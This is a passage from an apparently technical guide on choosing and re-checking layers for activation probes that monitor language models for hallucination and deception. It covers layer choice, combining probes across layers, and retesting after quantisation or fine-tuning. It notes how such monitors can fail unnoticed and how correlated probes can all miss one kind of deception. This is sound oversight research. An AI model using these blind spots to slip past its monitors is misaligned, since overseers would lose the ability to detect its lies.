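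For the most detached translations, the attention measure had an AUROC above 0.93 in layers 1 to 4, but only 0.58 in layer 0 and 0.75 in layer 5. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct translation, so 0.5 is guessing. For translations that repeated themselves, the measure fell to 0.37 in the last layer, worse than guessing. A second detector, which compared the attention with that of known good translations, scored about 0.8 on the same errors in every layer, so for these errors the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of layer.

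### Choosing layers for a monitor

The most direct way to choose a layer to monitor is to train a probe at each candidate layer and compare the probes on held-out labelled examples. Ablation can't replace this comparison, because it doesn't measure how well a property can be read from a layer. Ablation might still help to choose between layers whose probes perform equally well. If the model doesn't depend on the signal a probe reads, later training could change that signal without changing the model's behaviour, and the monitor would stop working without anyone noticing.

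Choosing which layer to probe may not deserve most of the effort. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes for deception. The design of the system prompt (the instructions placed before the text) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer. Choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, since a developer wouldn't normally know in advance which type to expect.

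Combining layers avoids relying on one choice. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains a probe on each of six layers to detect lies. For some of its probes, the combined score is the average over layers of

σ(s for the lie) − σ(s for the truthful answer)

where s is a layer's raw score and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The method drops any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more, since guessing gives about 0.69. All six layers passed, and the worst had a loss of 0.51. This rule selects layers by how well their probes learned the task, and it leaves the evaluation data untouched.

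Averaging probes from different layers helps less when their errors are correlated. If six probes have errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the typical error by 59% when the errors are independent, but by only 9% when each pair has a correlation of 0.8. Neighbouring layers share most of their information through the residual connection, so probing layers spread across the network is likely to work better than probing six in a row. But correlated probes can all miss the same kind of deception, so a monitor should also include checks that don't use activations, such as reviewing the model's actions.

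### When to measure again

A map of critical modules describes one version of a model on one set of tasks, and compression can change which modules are critical. *ScaleBITS* (2026) found that sensitivity estimates from a full-precision model were no longer accurate after heavy quantisation. To measure sensitivity in the quantised model, the researchers stored the whole model in three bits, restored one layer at a time to 16 bits and recorded the change in loss. These measurements are more useful to a developer who will store most of the weights at low precision.

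Further training did not change which layers mattered most for mathematics in two language models, but it made the final layer critical in the chest X-ray networks. A developer can't tell in advance whether fine-tuning will change which modules are critical, so it is safer to repeat the single-module tests afterwards. Fine-tuning can also change the activations that a probe reads, so the probe needs retesting on labelled examples even if the model's answers look the same, and retraining if its accuracy has fallen.

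A new task also needs new measurements, because the critical modules often change with the task, and the best layers for probes can change too. In Jiang's small models, the transformer's activations encoded the number of open brackets from the first layer onward, but on the odd-or-even task the information built up gradually over the layers. Repeating all the single tests in the 30-module example takes half an hour, so a developer could do it for every new version and every important new use.
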